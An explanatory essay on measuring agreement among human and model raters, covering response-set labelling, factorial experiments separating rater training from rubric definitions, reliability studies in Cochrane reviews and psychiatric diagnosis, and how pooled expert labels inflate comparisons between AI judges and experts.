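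Guerdan and colleagues developed the framework for teams that want to replace human raters with a model judge. These teams usually ask people to choose one answer per item, then select the model that agrees with them most. The experiments tested this practice with nine commercial AI models on 11 tasks, including judging whether online comments are toxic, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether news summaries are fluent and accurate. According to the preprint, each task had 200 items, and each model answered every item ten times in each format. The toxicity task deliberately used comments on which people had disagreed.

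The researchers then considered two uses for a judge. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to block, and its score is the share of its decisions that match the human raters' decisions. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates what share of outputs have a property such as toxicity, and its bias is the difference between its estimate and the human raters' estimate.

For both uses, an output counts as toxic if at least a set proportion of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. That threshold is a policy choice, and it can allow doubts that don't show up in single-label votes to change the outcome. In the example above, 60% of the group split into two camps find "harmful" reasonable, compared with 90% of the group for whom both labels fit. With a threshold of 70%, a filter would block the answer based on the second group's response sets but not the first's, although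 the two groups' votes are the same.

Judges chosen by their agreement with single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets, as Guerdan and colleagues report. The preprint's first results, from five models and one toxicity dataset, had put the figure at 34%. The loss arises because models and people resolve doubt differently. An example in the preprint shows how this can favor the wrong judge:

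| | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Choose yes when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Judge W's opinions are identical to those of the human raters, but it chooses "yes" when in doubt and they choose "no". Judge Z's opinions differ from theirs, but it happens to produce the same votes. Z therefore scores higher on ordinary agreement. The appendix mistakenly gives the share of Z's responses that accept "no" as 60% instead of 100%. Correcting this raises Z's squared error from 0.01 to 0.17, which makes the example stronger.

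The choice of method matters more for some tasks and some uses of the judge than for others. On one of the sentence tasks, the judge with the best kappa also estimated prevalence best. For the fluency of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement with single choices. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Prevalence estimates can also hide mistakes that matter for filtering. If a judge wrongly blocks ten answers and wrongly passes ten others, it has made 20 mistakes, but its prevalence estimate has no bias.

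However, the researchers had only people's existing single choices, so they simulated the response sets with a parameter β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one. If 40 of 100 raters chose "toxic" and β is 0.3, 18 of the other 60 also count as accepting it, which raises the share from 40% to 58%. The researchers varied β over the range measured in the models, which for fluency was 0.1 to 0.53. The best measure based on single choices did almost as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The 31% is therefore an estimate for the case where people who choose the negative label would also accept the positive one about as often as models do, and nobody knows yet whether they would.

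The simulation is also lopsided, because raters who chose "toxic" never accept "not toxic". According to the preprint's conversion tables, a simulated rater who chose "not toxic" but also accepts "toxic" gets a set containing only "toxic". The model requires the set to include the label the rater chose. The missing label would not change the filtering and prevalence decisions, which depend only on how many raters accept "toxic", but it could change the response-set measure the researchers used to compare judges.

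### What overlapping sets reveal

To diagnose low agreement, a team can ask raters to mark every label they find defensible, then check whether those who disagreed have a label in common. Suppose the two raters from the original table do this for their 32 disputed answers, mixed in with some of the others. They share at least one label on 24 of the disputed answers and none on the remaining 8.

For each of the 24 items, both raters accept at least one of the same labels. A rule selecting that label would not force either rater to use one they reject, so the construct looks underdefined rather than contested. Such rules could raise agreement from 68% to 92%. With more labels and raters, the team should check that all the raters have an acceptable label in common. If one rater accepts entailment and neutral, another neutral and contradiction, and a third entailment and contradiction, every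 pair shares a label but no label is acceptable to all three.

On the other 8 answers, each rater rejects the other's label, so the team will need second readings and the raters' reasons to tell whether a rater made a mistake or applied a different standard.

Including answers the raters agreed on is important because raters can agree by chance. If raters who accept both labels choose between them by coin flip, they should agree about as often as they disagree, and those agreements hide the same ambiguity.

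Overlap is weaker evidence of ambiguity if raters mark both labels because they don't know the answer. In the hard-item account, honest raters might mark both labels on all 64 difficult answers, where a pharmacologist would mark only one. Instructions that ask which labels "could reasonably apply" make this more likely. The team should ask raters whether both labels are defensible given everything in the answer, and give them a separate "can't tell" option.

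### Marking too much or too little

A rater who marks every label can never contradict anyone. If enough raters do this, out of laziness or to avoid commitment, almost all disagreement will look like ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the notes lguerdan posted for the project's software, responds to this concern that forcing one choice hides uncertainty without eliminating it. That is true, but it doesn't help a team tell honest uncertainty from evasion. Adding some items with an obvious answer would help, since a rater who marks "harmful" as a reasonable label for a cake recipe is probably not reading the items.

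Even conscientious raters may disagree about what counts as a reasonable label. One may mark a label only if it is about as good as the alternative, while another may mark any label that somebody could defend. "Reasonable label" is then ambiguous, like the construct the team was trying to study. A few worked examples in the instructions would reduce this disagreement, although raters might copy them too closely.

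The opposite problem is that raters can mark only the interpretations they notice. If one rater misses the irony in a joke and another sees only the irony, their labels will not overlap, even though each might accept both labels after seeing the other reading. Raters in the VariErr study could choose several labels but averaged just under one per item, yet they later accepted most of one another's explanations. A lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence that the construct is contested until the raters have seen each other's readings.

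The amount of work and data that response sets require depends mostly on the number of options. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets could make yes-or-no tasks easier, because raters no longer have to decide close calls. With many options, raters have to consider each one separately. A 5-point scale has 31 possible response sets. The researchers reduced their 5-point scales to two categories because eight ratings per summary were too few to estimate so many. Their method doesn't cover continuous scales, such as a score from 1 to 100.

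A team with existing single-choice data can save money by collecting both single answers and response sets on only a small sample. In the simulations, about 100 pairs of ratings were enough to convert the remaining votes and choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets. But the conversion assumes that raters who pick one answer would also accept another at the same rate for every item. Hardly anyone who calls a cake recipe "not harmful" would also accept "harmful", but many might for political satire. An average rate can't show which items are ambiguous, so a team that wants to repair its rubric needs response sets for the disputed items.

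In simulations with 50 artificial judges, errors in the response sets had little effect on which judge came out best, partly because the simulated errors were unrelated to the differences between judges. However, raters' mistakes that consistently favored one label substantially distorted estimates of prevalence.

### "Unsure" options and confidence scores

Teams that want to record doubt more often add an "unsure" option or ask raters how confident they are. These can look interchangeable with response sets, but they record different things:

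| What the rater thinks | Response set | "Unsure" option | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is defensible | "Harmful" | "Harmful" | High |
| Both labels are defensible | Both | "Unsure", or either label | Could be high or low |
| I don't know enough to judge | Both, or a guess | "Unsure" | Low |

On a yes-or-no task, an "unsure" option works as well as a response set if the instructions define it to mean only "both answers are reasonable". Guerdan and colleagues recommend such an option, which they call "maybe". In their simulations, using one rating per item with this option led to the selection of judges as good as those chosen using three ratings per item without it. If "unsure" is left undefined, raters may choose it because they lack knowledge, because the item lacks information, or because they want to move on. On tasks with three or more labels, "unsure" also doesn't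 show which labels a rater is torn between.

How the team processes the answers also matters. In the experiments' toxicity data, "no" and "unsure" were a single category, so a rater who could not decide whether a comment was toxic counted the same as one who said it wasn't.

Confidence scores record degrees of doubt better than response sets do, and they work with long scales, where response sets are impractical. But people use them differently, and a low score could mean either that an item is difficult or that it is ambiguous. A high score does not rule out ambiguity, since a rater may be fully confident that an answer breaks the company's policy while recognizing that a colleague could reasonably read the policy another way. To separate these cases, a team could ask raters which labels are defensible and, separately, whether they have enough knowledge and information to judge.

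## Changing the training, the definition or the information

Patterns in existing ratings usually fit several explanations because they don't come from experiments. Physicians disagreed more about HealthBench conversations that lacked information, but the missing information may not have been the reason. A team can test this by adding the information to a random half of those conversations and comparing agreement between the two halves.

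If training alone raises agreement, the raters were the limit. If only a sharper definition or added facts do, the task was.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests several changes at once by trying them in every combination. Suppose the team whose two raters had a kappa of 0.36 recruits 48 new raters and divides them at random into 24 pairs. Half of the pairs receive eight hours of training, and half use a revised definition of harm that settles the open cases. This makes four groups of six pairs, and every pair labels the same 100 new answers. Here are invented average kappas for two possible results:

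| Training | Definition | Kappa if the raters were the limit | Kappa if the definition was the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Eight hours | Original | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| None | Revised | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Eight hours | Revised | 0.71 | 0.78 |

If weak raters limit agreement, training adds an average of 0.31 to kappa and revising the definition adds only 0.04. If the definition limits agreement, revising it adds an average of 0.32 and training adds 0.10. That 0.10 is the average of 0.03 under the original definition and 0.17 under the revised one. We would expect this difference if the original definition left many cases open, because even skilled raters can't find an answer that the rubric doesn't contain. A team that tested training only with the original definition would have concluded that it was not worth doing.

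The team can add information as a third factor by telling half of the pairs in each group who asked the question, such as a teenager or a nurse. This would make eight groups of three pairs, but the team would not need more raters, because it would still compare 12 pairs with 12 others for each factor. If the added facts raise kappa regardless of training and definition, the raters had been guessing those facts. Added facts can also lower agreement, because raters may weigh them differently.

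The team should assign raters at random because those who volunteer for eight hours of training are probably more careful to begin with. The untrained pairs should spend the same time labeling practice answers without feedback, so that practice alone cannot explain the difference. The 100 test answers have to be new, since raters may remember the verdict on any answer they discussed in training. They should also come from the same source as the old ones, because a set with fewer borderline answers would raise agreement by itself.

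The results also need uncertainty intervals. With a single pair in each group, Bland's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.55 for the 0.32 that training adds under the original definition. This interval is too narrow, because the formula accounts for chance in which answers were chosen but not in which raters were. With six pairs per group, the team can measure how much pairs differ. If kappas within a group have a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval for each average effect is about ±0.13. An effect of 0.31 is then clearly above zero, but an effect of 0.04 could be anything from −0.09 to 0.17, so the team could not conclude that the original definition was fine.

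If a lesson settles a case the rubric leaves open, such as "count any dose above the maximum on the label as harmful", it is part of the definition, even if a trainer only says it aloud. The groups with the revised definition should receive it, whether or not they are trained.

The same experiment is much cheaper with model judges, and one model can serve in every group if it makes each judgment with no memory of its others. A stronger model or more time to reason replaces training, and the revised definition goes into the prompt. Worked examples in the prompt can both train the judge and revise the definition, so they count as part of the definition if they settle cases it left open. The team still needs several different models, not just repeated runs of one.

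### Skill or missing rules?

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a tool for judging how likely a clinical trial is to be biased. Reviewers grade aspects of the trial, such as whether patients knew which treatment they received, as low, high or unclear risk. Several studies had found low agreement between reviewers. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* (2017), da Costa, Beckett and colleagues tested whether training would improve agreement.

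The researchers recruited four doctoral students of physical therapy who had never used the tool and randomly assigned two to each kind of training. All four attended a one-hour lecture on the types of bias. The two with minimal training then received only optional reading. The other two received standardized instructions and graded ten practice articles, which an experienced rater discussed with them. Their training took about eight hours. Each student then graded 56 trials of treatments for knee osteoarthritis on six items. Each pair then settled its differences by discussion, and the researchers compared the joint grades with those of two experienced raters.

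| Weighted kappa, range across the items | Minimal training | Standardized training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Between their joint grades and the experienced raters' | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The untrained students may have been less skilled, but they also lacked rules that the training supplied, according to the trial's protocol, *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* (da Costa, Resta and colleagues, 2014). For missing outcome data, the instructions set drop-out rates that separated low risk from high risk. Trained students also had to treat the blinding of patients and therapists as always necessary, whereas under Cochrane's handbook reviewers first consider whether blinding matters for the outcome in question. One pair therefore had both better training and a fuller rubric, while the other had neither. The trial lacked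 the two mixed groups of a factorial experiment, one with only the better training and one with only the fuller rubric, so it can't separate the two effects.

Rater deficiency and an underdefined rubric both seem to have contributed to the disagreement, on different items. On patient blinding, the students with minimal training had a kappa of no more than 0.38 with each other, but after discussion their joint grades matched the experienced raters' with a kappa of 0.81. They could evidently work out most of the answers without extra rules, so many of their disagreements were probably slips. On missing outcome data, their joint grades reached only 0.10, compared with about 0.62 for the trained pair. This item had the new drop-out thresholds, and two students are unlikely to arrive at someone else's threshold by discussion.

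The trained students agreed perfectly with each other on the blinding of outcome assessors, but their kappa with the experienced raters was only 0.41. They had apparently all learned the same interpretation of the instructions, which differed from their teachers'.

da Costa and colleagues describe the small number of raters as "unproblematic for statistical precision". That is true only of precision about the 56 trials. With one pair in each group, the p-values below 0.001 say nothing about how another pair of students would have done, and the researchers acknowledge that the pairs may have differed from the start. All four students also guessed which training they had received, so those with minimal training may have tried less hard.

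Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, come closer to testing the effect of rules alone, because their four raters were already highly experienced. The raters applied a newer version of the tool to trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. On five calibration studies, Fleiss' kappa for the overall judgment was −0.15. They then wrote instructions for answering the tool's questions in this review. Kappa rose to 0.11 for those five studies and was 0.42 for the remaining eleven.

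If experts need an additional document to agree at all, the tool probably leaves a lot to interpretation. However, only 0.26 of the rise in agreement from −0.15 to 0.42 occurred on the same studies. The other 0.31 is a difference between two sets of studies, and the second set may have been easier to judge. There was no comparison group, and the raters also gained practice during the calibration and writing, which took about 40 hours.

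### When training fails

In other studies, agreement stays low after training. Researchers may then conclude that the raters have reached the agreement ceiling, but the RELY studies in Switzerland show why this is premature. Psychiatrists in these studies estimated how much work, from 0% to 100%, a person claiming disability benefits for a mental disorder could still do. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, and three others watched the video. The second study doubled the hours of training and reduced the delay before the psychiatrists used it. Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, report these results for capacity to do a suitable alternative job:

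| | RELY 1 | RELY 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 19 | 35 |
| Claimants | 30 | 40 |
| Average time from training to rating | 404 days | 41 days |
| Variance between claimants | 457 | 292 |
| Variance between psychiatrists | 88 | 50 |
| Residual variance | 515 | 328 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Standard error of measurement, in percentage points | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| Pairs of ratings no more than 25 points apart | 61.6% | 73.6% |

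The intraclass correlation suggests that the extra training achieved nothing, while the standard error, which is the typical size of the disagreement in percentage points, fell by a fifth. Both results are correct, because all three variances shrank by roughly the same proportion and the correlation depends only on their relative sizes. If the claimants had varied as much as in the first study while the other variances stayed at their new level, the correlation would have been 457 / (457 + 50 + 328) = 0.55. But training may not have caused the smaller errors. The psychiatrists in RELY 2 rated fewer people as fully able or fully unable to work, and avoiding the ends of a scale reduces both the disagreement among raters and the differences between claimants.

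The improvement is easier to interpret in the ratings of claimants' capacity to do their last job. The variance between psychiatrists fell from 263 to 76, but the residual variance rose from 415 to 493, which suggests that the psychiatrists became more alike in overall strictness without agreeing more about individual claimants.

Even the smaller error was far too large. In a survey, three-quarters of psychiatrists wanted two experts to differ by no more than 25 points. For 95% of pairs to meet that limit, the standard error would have to be at most 25 / (1.96 × √2) = 9.0 points.

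RELY could not isolate the effect of training, because the definition and the information changed along with it. Administrative changes in the Swiss government had disrupted the plan for a randomized trial, so the researchers compared two separate studies. The second had better descriptions of the alternative jobs, and it reused the 15 videos from the first in which the interviews had followed the recommended method most closely.

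There is also good evidence that the psychiatrists didn't follow their training. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026) report in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* that interviewers in RELY 1 seldom asked claimants how they saw their own limitations at work, a central part of the method. Psychiatrists agreed more about claimants whose interviews covered work more fully. That could be because the method helps, or because claimants with clear-cut problems are easier both to interview about work and to rate.

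The instrument may also have contributed to the low agreement. Before estimating work capacity, the psychiatrists rated 13 abilities, such as endurance and flexibility, from 0 (no limitation) to 4 (complete disability). The intraclass correlation for the average of these ratings was just 0.26 for alternative work. The manual defined a 1 as a mild limitation that does not affect work capacity, yet when the ratings averaged 1, the psychiatrists' estimates of work capacity ranged from 5% to 100%.

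Kunz and colleagues go too far in treating the estimates below 100% as user errors, because the manual's definition applies to each of the 13 ratings, not to their average. A claimant with six moderate limitations, one mild one and six abilities with no limitation also averages 1, and by the manual's definition moderate limitations affect work capacity. Endurance ratings averaged 1.68, almost twice the overall average of 0.87, so such mixtures were probably common. Part of the spread may therefore come from the lack of a clear rule for turning 13 ratings into one percentage. The researchers favor inadequate training as the main explanation, but they concede that they can't say whether the training or the instrument failed.

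The construct may also be contested. Some clinicians firmly believe that patients with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, are unable to work, and others strongly disagree. Kunz and colleagues describe work capacity as a social notion that contains implicit values. Better interviewing will not settle how much pain a person should have to tolerate at work, though legislators could impose a rule.

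Training can fail because it was too short, because raters forgot or ignored it, or because it taught the wrong skill. Failure for any of these reasons doesn't show how much well-trained raters could agree. The three psychiatrists' continued disagreement about AI responses after a 90-minute calibration session doesn't show this either. Failed training is evidence of a ceiling on agreement only if the team shows that the training worked in other respects. The team could include some items that the rubric clearly decides and vary the amount of training. If raters get 70% of those items right after two hours and 98% after twenty, but kappa on the remaining items stays at 0.40, a ceiling becomes plausible. A revised definition needs a similar check, since raters may never have read it.

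### Explicit criteria in psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to improve agreement by rewriting their definitions. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes an early study supporting this approach, by Ward and others (1962). Two psychiatrists interviewed each patient a few minutes apart, then met to work out why their diagnoses differed. They attributed 62.5% of the disagreement to inadequate diagnostic categories, 32.5% to inconsistency in the clinicians and 5% to inconsistency in the patients.

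These percentages come from the psychiatrists' own explanations of their disagreements. A psychiatrist who has just contradicted a colleague may find it easier to blame the manual than the interview, and nobody tested the explanation by changing the categories. *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), from the same research group, reported that pairs of psychiatrists agreed on a specific diagnosis for 54% of 153 patients. Counting each psychiatrist's alternative diagnosis as well raised this to 82%. The increase is consistent with categories that overlapped, but allowing two diagnoses each would produce more matches even if they didn't. The paper still recommends better training in diagnosis, better interviewing and more uniform procedures.

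American psychiatry put most of its effort into the categories. Researchers in St. Louis wrote explicit criteria for 15 conditions, others expanded them to 25, and in 1980 the third edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM-III) gave clinicians detailed criteria for many disorders. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, collected kappas from before and after the change:

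| Diagnosis | Review of early studies, 1974 | Study with explicit criteria, 1977 | DSM-III field trials, 1980 | DSM-5 field trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41* | 0.82 | 0.83* | 0.56 |
| Depression | 0.41* | 0.55 | 0.83* | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

*One figure for mania, depression and other mood disorders together.

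The first three columns suggest that explicit criteria improved agreement, but in the last column agreement appears to fall again. The standard for acceptable agreement has also dropped. The 1974 review regarded only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory, while the DSM-5 trials called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". On that basis, the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* considers the old problem of telling schizophrenia from bipolar and schizoaffective disorder largely resolved, even though the kappa for schizophrenia was lower than in 1974.

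But the columns differ in much more than their definitions. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions in their usual way, and the sample included patients with several disorders. In the DSM-III trials, a third of the patients had only one interview, which both clinicians rated. The DSM-IV trials mostly used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians.

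In the DSM-5 field trials, major depression had a kappa of 0.28 across four adult sites (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). Its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, so a worse definition can't explain why the figure was lower than in the trials of that edition. David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so the two clinicians may have seen the patient in different states. They may also have asked different questions. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair*, a meta-analysis covering schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, suggests that the two kinds of interview may lead to different diagnoses because they uncover different information. The trial design can't fully explain the low figure for depression, however, since post-traumatic stress disorder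 (PTSD) reached 0.67 in the same trials.

The trials came closest to testing a definition with generalized anxiety disorder, where the researchers could apply both the old and the proposed criteria to the same patients. Reliability hardly changed, which shows only that this revision did not help. For other diagnoses, agreement under the same criteria varied widely between hospitals. The kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The clinicians, their patients or their ways of working must have differed in some way that affected agreement.

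Boberg and colleagues used written cases, so all doctors who diagnosed a given case had the same information. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine cases each, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Agreement was similar among psychiatrists (0.50) and psychiatrists in training (0.45), and did not differ significantly by years of experience. Unequal information and inexperience are therefore unlikely to be the main causes of low agreement, though experience does not guarantee skill in applying criteria.

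In one of the cases, 41% of the doctors chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. The doctors were using the World Health Organization's ICD-10, which gives some disorders precedence over others, but they did not apply this ranking consistently. Boberg and colleagues suggest that refining the criteria may not be enough to produce high agreement. That may be right, but they hadn't told the doctors to work through the criteria systematically, so the study tested the doctors' diagnostic habits more than the criteria. In a survey, *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, more than half of the clinicians said they had diagnosed schizophrenia when a patient did not meet the DSM criteria. An obvious next experiment would reuse the written cases and give a random half of the doctors a checklist of the criteria and the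 order of precedence.

### Agreement at the expense of validity

A narrower definition can also raise agreement by replacing the construct with something easier to rate. For example, a rule might count any answer that mentions a weapon as harmful. The Cochrane trial made a milder substitution by having students treat blinding as always necessary instead of judging whether a lack of it could have affected the result. That is reasonable for trials in which patients report their own pain, but da Costa and colleagues warn that some of their rules may not suit reviews of other questions.

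DSM-III contained a similar shortcut. It ranked disorders strictly, so a clinician who diagnosed major depression would not also diagnose generalized anxiety disorder, which removed many opportunities to disagree. A large population study then showed that the ranking discarded a lot of useful clinical information, and later editions dropped much of the ranking. As a result, one clinician may now diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol problem, while another thinks that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. Regier and colleagues point out that this would produce high agreement on PTSD and low agreement on the other diagnoses. Part of the low kappa for depression may result from recording patients' disorders more completely.

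However, this objection doesn't justify leaving a definition vague, because unreliable ratings can't predict anything well. Test theory makes this precise:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the harmfulness ratings have an intraclass correlation of 0.36 and correlate 0.30 with an outcome, such as whether specialists following the answer in a safe test could cause damage. A revised definition then raises the intraclass correlation to 0.81. If the ratings still measure the same construct, their correlation with the outcome should rise by a factor of √(0.81 / 0.36) = 1.5, to 0.45. If it stays at 0.30, the true correlation has fallen by a third, and the new definition leaves out part of what made the ratings useful. The team should make this comparison on new answers, with confidence intervals, because chance could easily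 produce a difference of 0.15 between two correlations in a sample of 100.

The outcome has to be independent of the ratings. Researchers could check risk-of-bias grades by seeing whether trials with a high-risk grade report larger benefits than other trials of the same treatment. For psychiatric diagnoses, they can look at the course of the illness and the response to treatment. Work capacity is harder to check, because a low estimate can qualify a claimant for benefits, which can affect whether they return to work.

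When there is no suitable outcome, a team can compare the ratings with related measures. *When Assessing Intra-Familial Relationships* (Falissard, Barry and colleagues, 2015) had sociologists, psychoanalysts and psychiatrists rate 194 adolescents' written accounts of their families. To protect reliability, the researchers described a typical situation for every score from 0 to 10. For example, on the scale for whether parents respected the adolescent's rights, a 2 meant feeling controlled, as in "my mother often checks on everything I do". Agreement within each discipline was good, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether this was because of the descriptions.

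Falissard and colleagues then found that a single factor, how positively the adolescents saw their families, explained more than half of the variance across all three disciplines' scales. This is good evidence that the disciplines were rating something in common. It also raises doubts about the individual scales, because a score for respecting rights that mostly reflects general happiness at home may be a poor measure of respect for rights. A valid rating should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different ones.

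The team could also read the items whose labels changed. They could pair answers that the new definition moved into the "harmful" category with answers that it moved out, and ask people who haven't seen the definition which answer in each pair is worse. If these people choose the newly harmless answer as often as the newly harmful one, the definition has probably raised agreement by drawing an arbitrary line.

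If people disagree about what the construct means, none of these checks is neutral. The two educators who disagreed about the tutor's hint might also choose different outcomes to test a rubric against. For example, one might choose whether the student finished the exercise, and the other whether the student could solve the next one alone. A rubric based on either educator's standard could then pass one test and fail the other.

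## Comparing models with experts

Comparing a model judge with experts who have already rated the items is cheaper than experimenting with training or definitions, which requires new ratings. If the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, people usually infer that it has reached the agreement ceiling and that any remaining disagreement comes from the construct.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used a check of this kind to validate their model judges. On samples of 135 items, the kappa between a judge and the majority label of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the task. They note that each value lies within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. But a judge can pass this test by only matching the kappa of the two experts who agree least. The comparison also favors the judge,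 because the majority label of five experts is more stable than the label of a single expert.

Contrary to what the usual inference assumes, a person or model can agree with the experts more than the experts agree with each other, and a model that matches the experts' level of agreement may not be as competent as they are.

### Experts' agreement is not an upper bound

Suppose the two raters who agreed on 68 of the 100 answers were experts. A perfect judge gives the correct label wherever there is one. How often it agrees with one of the experts depends on why they disagreed:

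| Account | Two experts | Perfect judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Weak raters: each expert is right 80% of the time | 68% | 80% |
| No answer: 64 answers have no correct label | 68% | 68% |
| Hard items: the experts guess on 64 answers | 68% | 68% |

If the experts are weak raters, a perfect judge agrees with an expert whenever that expert is right, so its agreement can exceed 68%. If 64 of the 100 answers have no correct label, the best any judge can expect is 68%, from agreeing on the 36 clear answers and on half of the rest by chance. A model that reliably agreed with individual experts 75% of the time would therefore rule out the explanation that those 64 answers have no correct label. It would not rule out a contested construct, because if 80% of experts prefer one label for each answer and 20% prefer the other, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with individual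 experts 80% of the time.

Under the hard-item account, agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other does not prove that a judge is equally competent. A judge who knows all 100 answers agrees with each expert 68% of the time, and so does another expert who guesses on 64 of them.

A model can also match the experts' 68% agreement rate while making obvious mistakes. On the 32 disputed answers, any label agrees with one expert and contradicts the other, so the model agrees with each expert on 16 of them on average. To reach 68%, it needs to agree with the experts on only 52 of the 68 answers they labeled the same way, and it can contradict both on the other 16. A team should read those 16 answers before deciding that the model is as good as its experts.

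### The arithmetic of pooled labels

Most studies compare the model with a pooled label, such as the experts' average score. To see how much this helps the model, suppose that each expert's score is the sum of a signal that all the experts share and an error of their own. The errors are unrelated, and any two experts correlate by r. If the scores have a variance of 1, the signal contributes r and the error 1 − r. Averaging k experts leaves the signal unchanged but divides the error variance by k, so the signal's share of the variance becomes:

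R = r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The earlier formula for observed correlations, known as the attenuation formula, then gives the correlation to expect in any comparison. Here are the results for the harmfulness labels, where r is 0.36, with a panel of nine, and for a study of managers, where r is 0.158:

| Comparison | Formula | Harmfulness labels | Managers |
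|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | r | 0.36 | 0.158 |
| One expert and the mean of k others | √(r × R) | 0.55 (k = 9) | 0.34 (k = 15) |
| Perfect predictor of the signal and one expert | √r | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Perfect predictor of the signal and the mean of k experts | √R | 0.91 (k = 9) | 0.87 (k = 16) |

An ordinary rater's correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.55 just because their labels are compared with the average of nine people's labels instead of one person's. If a study reports the first figure for its experts and the second for its model, the model will look much better than the experts even though it is only as good as one of them.

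In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen practicing managers and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated ten pieces of business advice from an AI model on four 5-point scales. The average rank correlation between managers was only 0.158, while the model's rank correlation with the mean of all 16 managers was 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the model's ratings follow the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any one expert's ratings follow another's. That can't be true of every pair, since the correlations between managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88.

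The fair comparison for 0.715 is 0.34, not 0.158, so pooling explains only part of the gap. The same arithmetic implies that the model correlates about 0.83 with the managers' shared signal and 0.33 with a single manager, twice the correlation between two managers. Despite their very low agreement, the managers apparently shared some idea of good advice that was hard to see in any one person's ratings, and the model's ratings reflected most of it. That idea could be a shared bias, such as a preference for confident writing.

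These estimates are rough. The formulas are for ordinary correlations, and ranks behave differently when there are many ties. There must have been many here, because the managers' scores averaged 4.58 out of 5. The sample is also small. If the 40 scores were independent, the 95% interval for the model's correlation would be about 0.5 to 0.84. But they are four scores for each of ten pieces of advice, so the real uncertainty is greater.

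The assumption that all pairs of experts correlate equally is clearly wrong in this study, and the error could change the conclusion. Suppose seven managers agreed perfectly and the other nine answered at random. The average correlation between pairs would be 0.175, close to the actual figure, while each of the seven would correlate 0.89 with the mean of the other 15 managers. The model would then be better than the average manager but worse than all seven competent ones. Calculating the held-out correlation separately for each manager would show whether this happened and would require no new ratings.

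Two sets of scores can also correlate highly but differ in level. The model's scores averaged 3.53, about a point below the managers', and only 57.5% of the model's scores were within one point of the managers' mean.

### When two experts are the reference

The effect of pooling is smaller with two experts, but it can still mislead. In Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, two clinically trained raters scored 60 AI responses to people in distress. They rated how much each response soothed the person, reframed the situation, or endorsed the person's own interpretation of events. Two model judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, did the same. The third column below is what the formula predicts for a third expert, treating kappa as if it were a correlation:

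| Behavior | Kappa between the two experts | Expected for a third expert against their mean | Models against their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

Endorsement was the only measure on which both models exceeded the experts' agreement, and it was also where the experts agreed least. Chi and colleagues rightly warn that averaging the experts' ratings can produce this result, so it does not show that the models outperform the experts. Averaging accounts for about a third of the gap, according to the formula. The rest may be chance, because the 95% interval for the experts' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the experts' kappa were 0.64, a third expert would reach 0.71, which is higher than both models.

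The choice of responses may also have helped the models. The researchers used Qwen's endorsement scores to pick responses that covered the whole range of those scores. This spreads out Qwen's scores, so it raises Qwen's agreement with the experts more than it raises the experts' agreement with each other. Claude probably benefited too, because its scores were similar to Qwen's.

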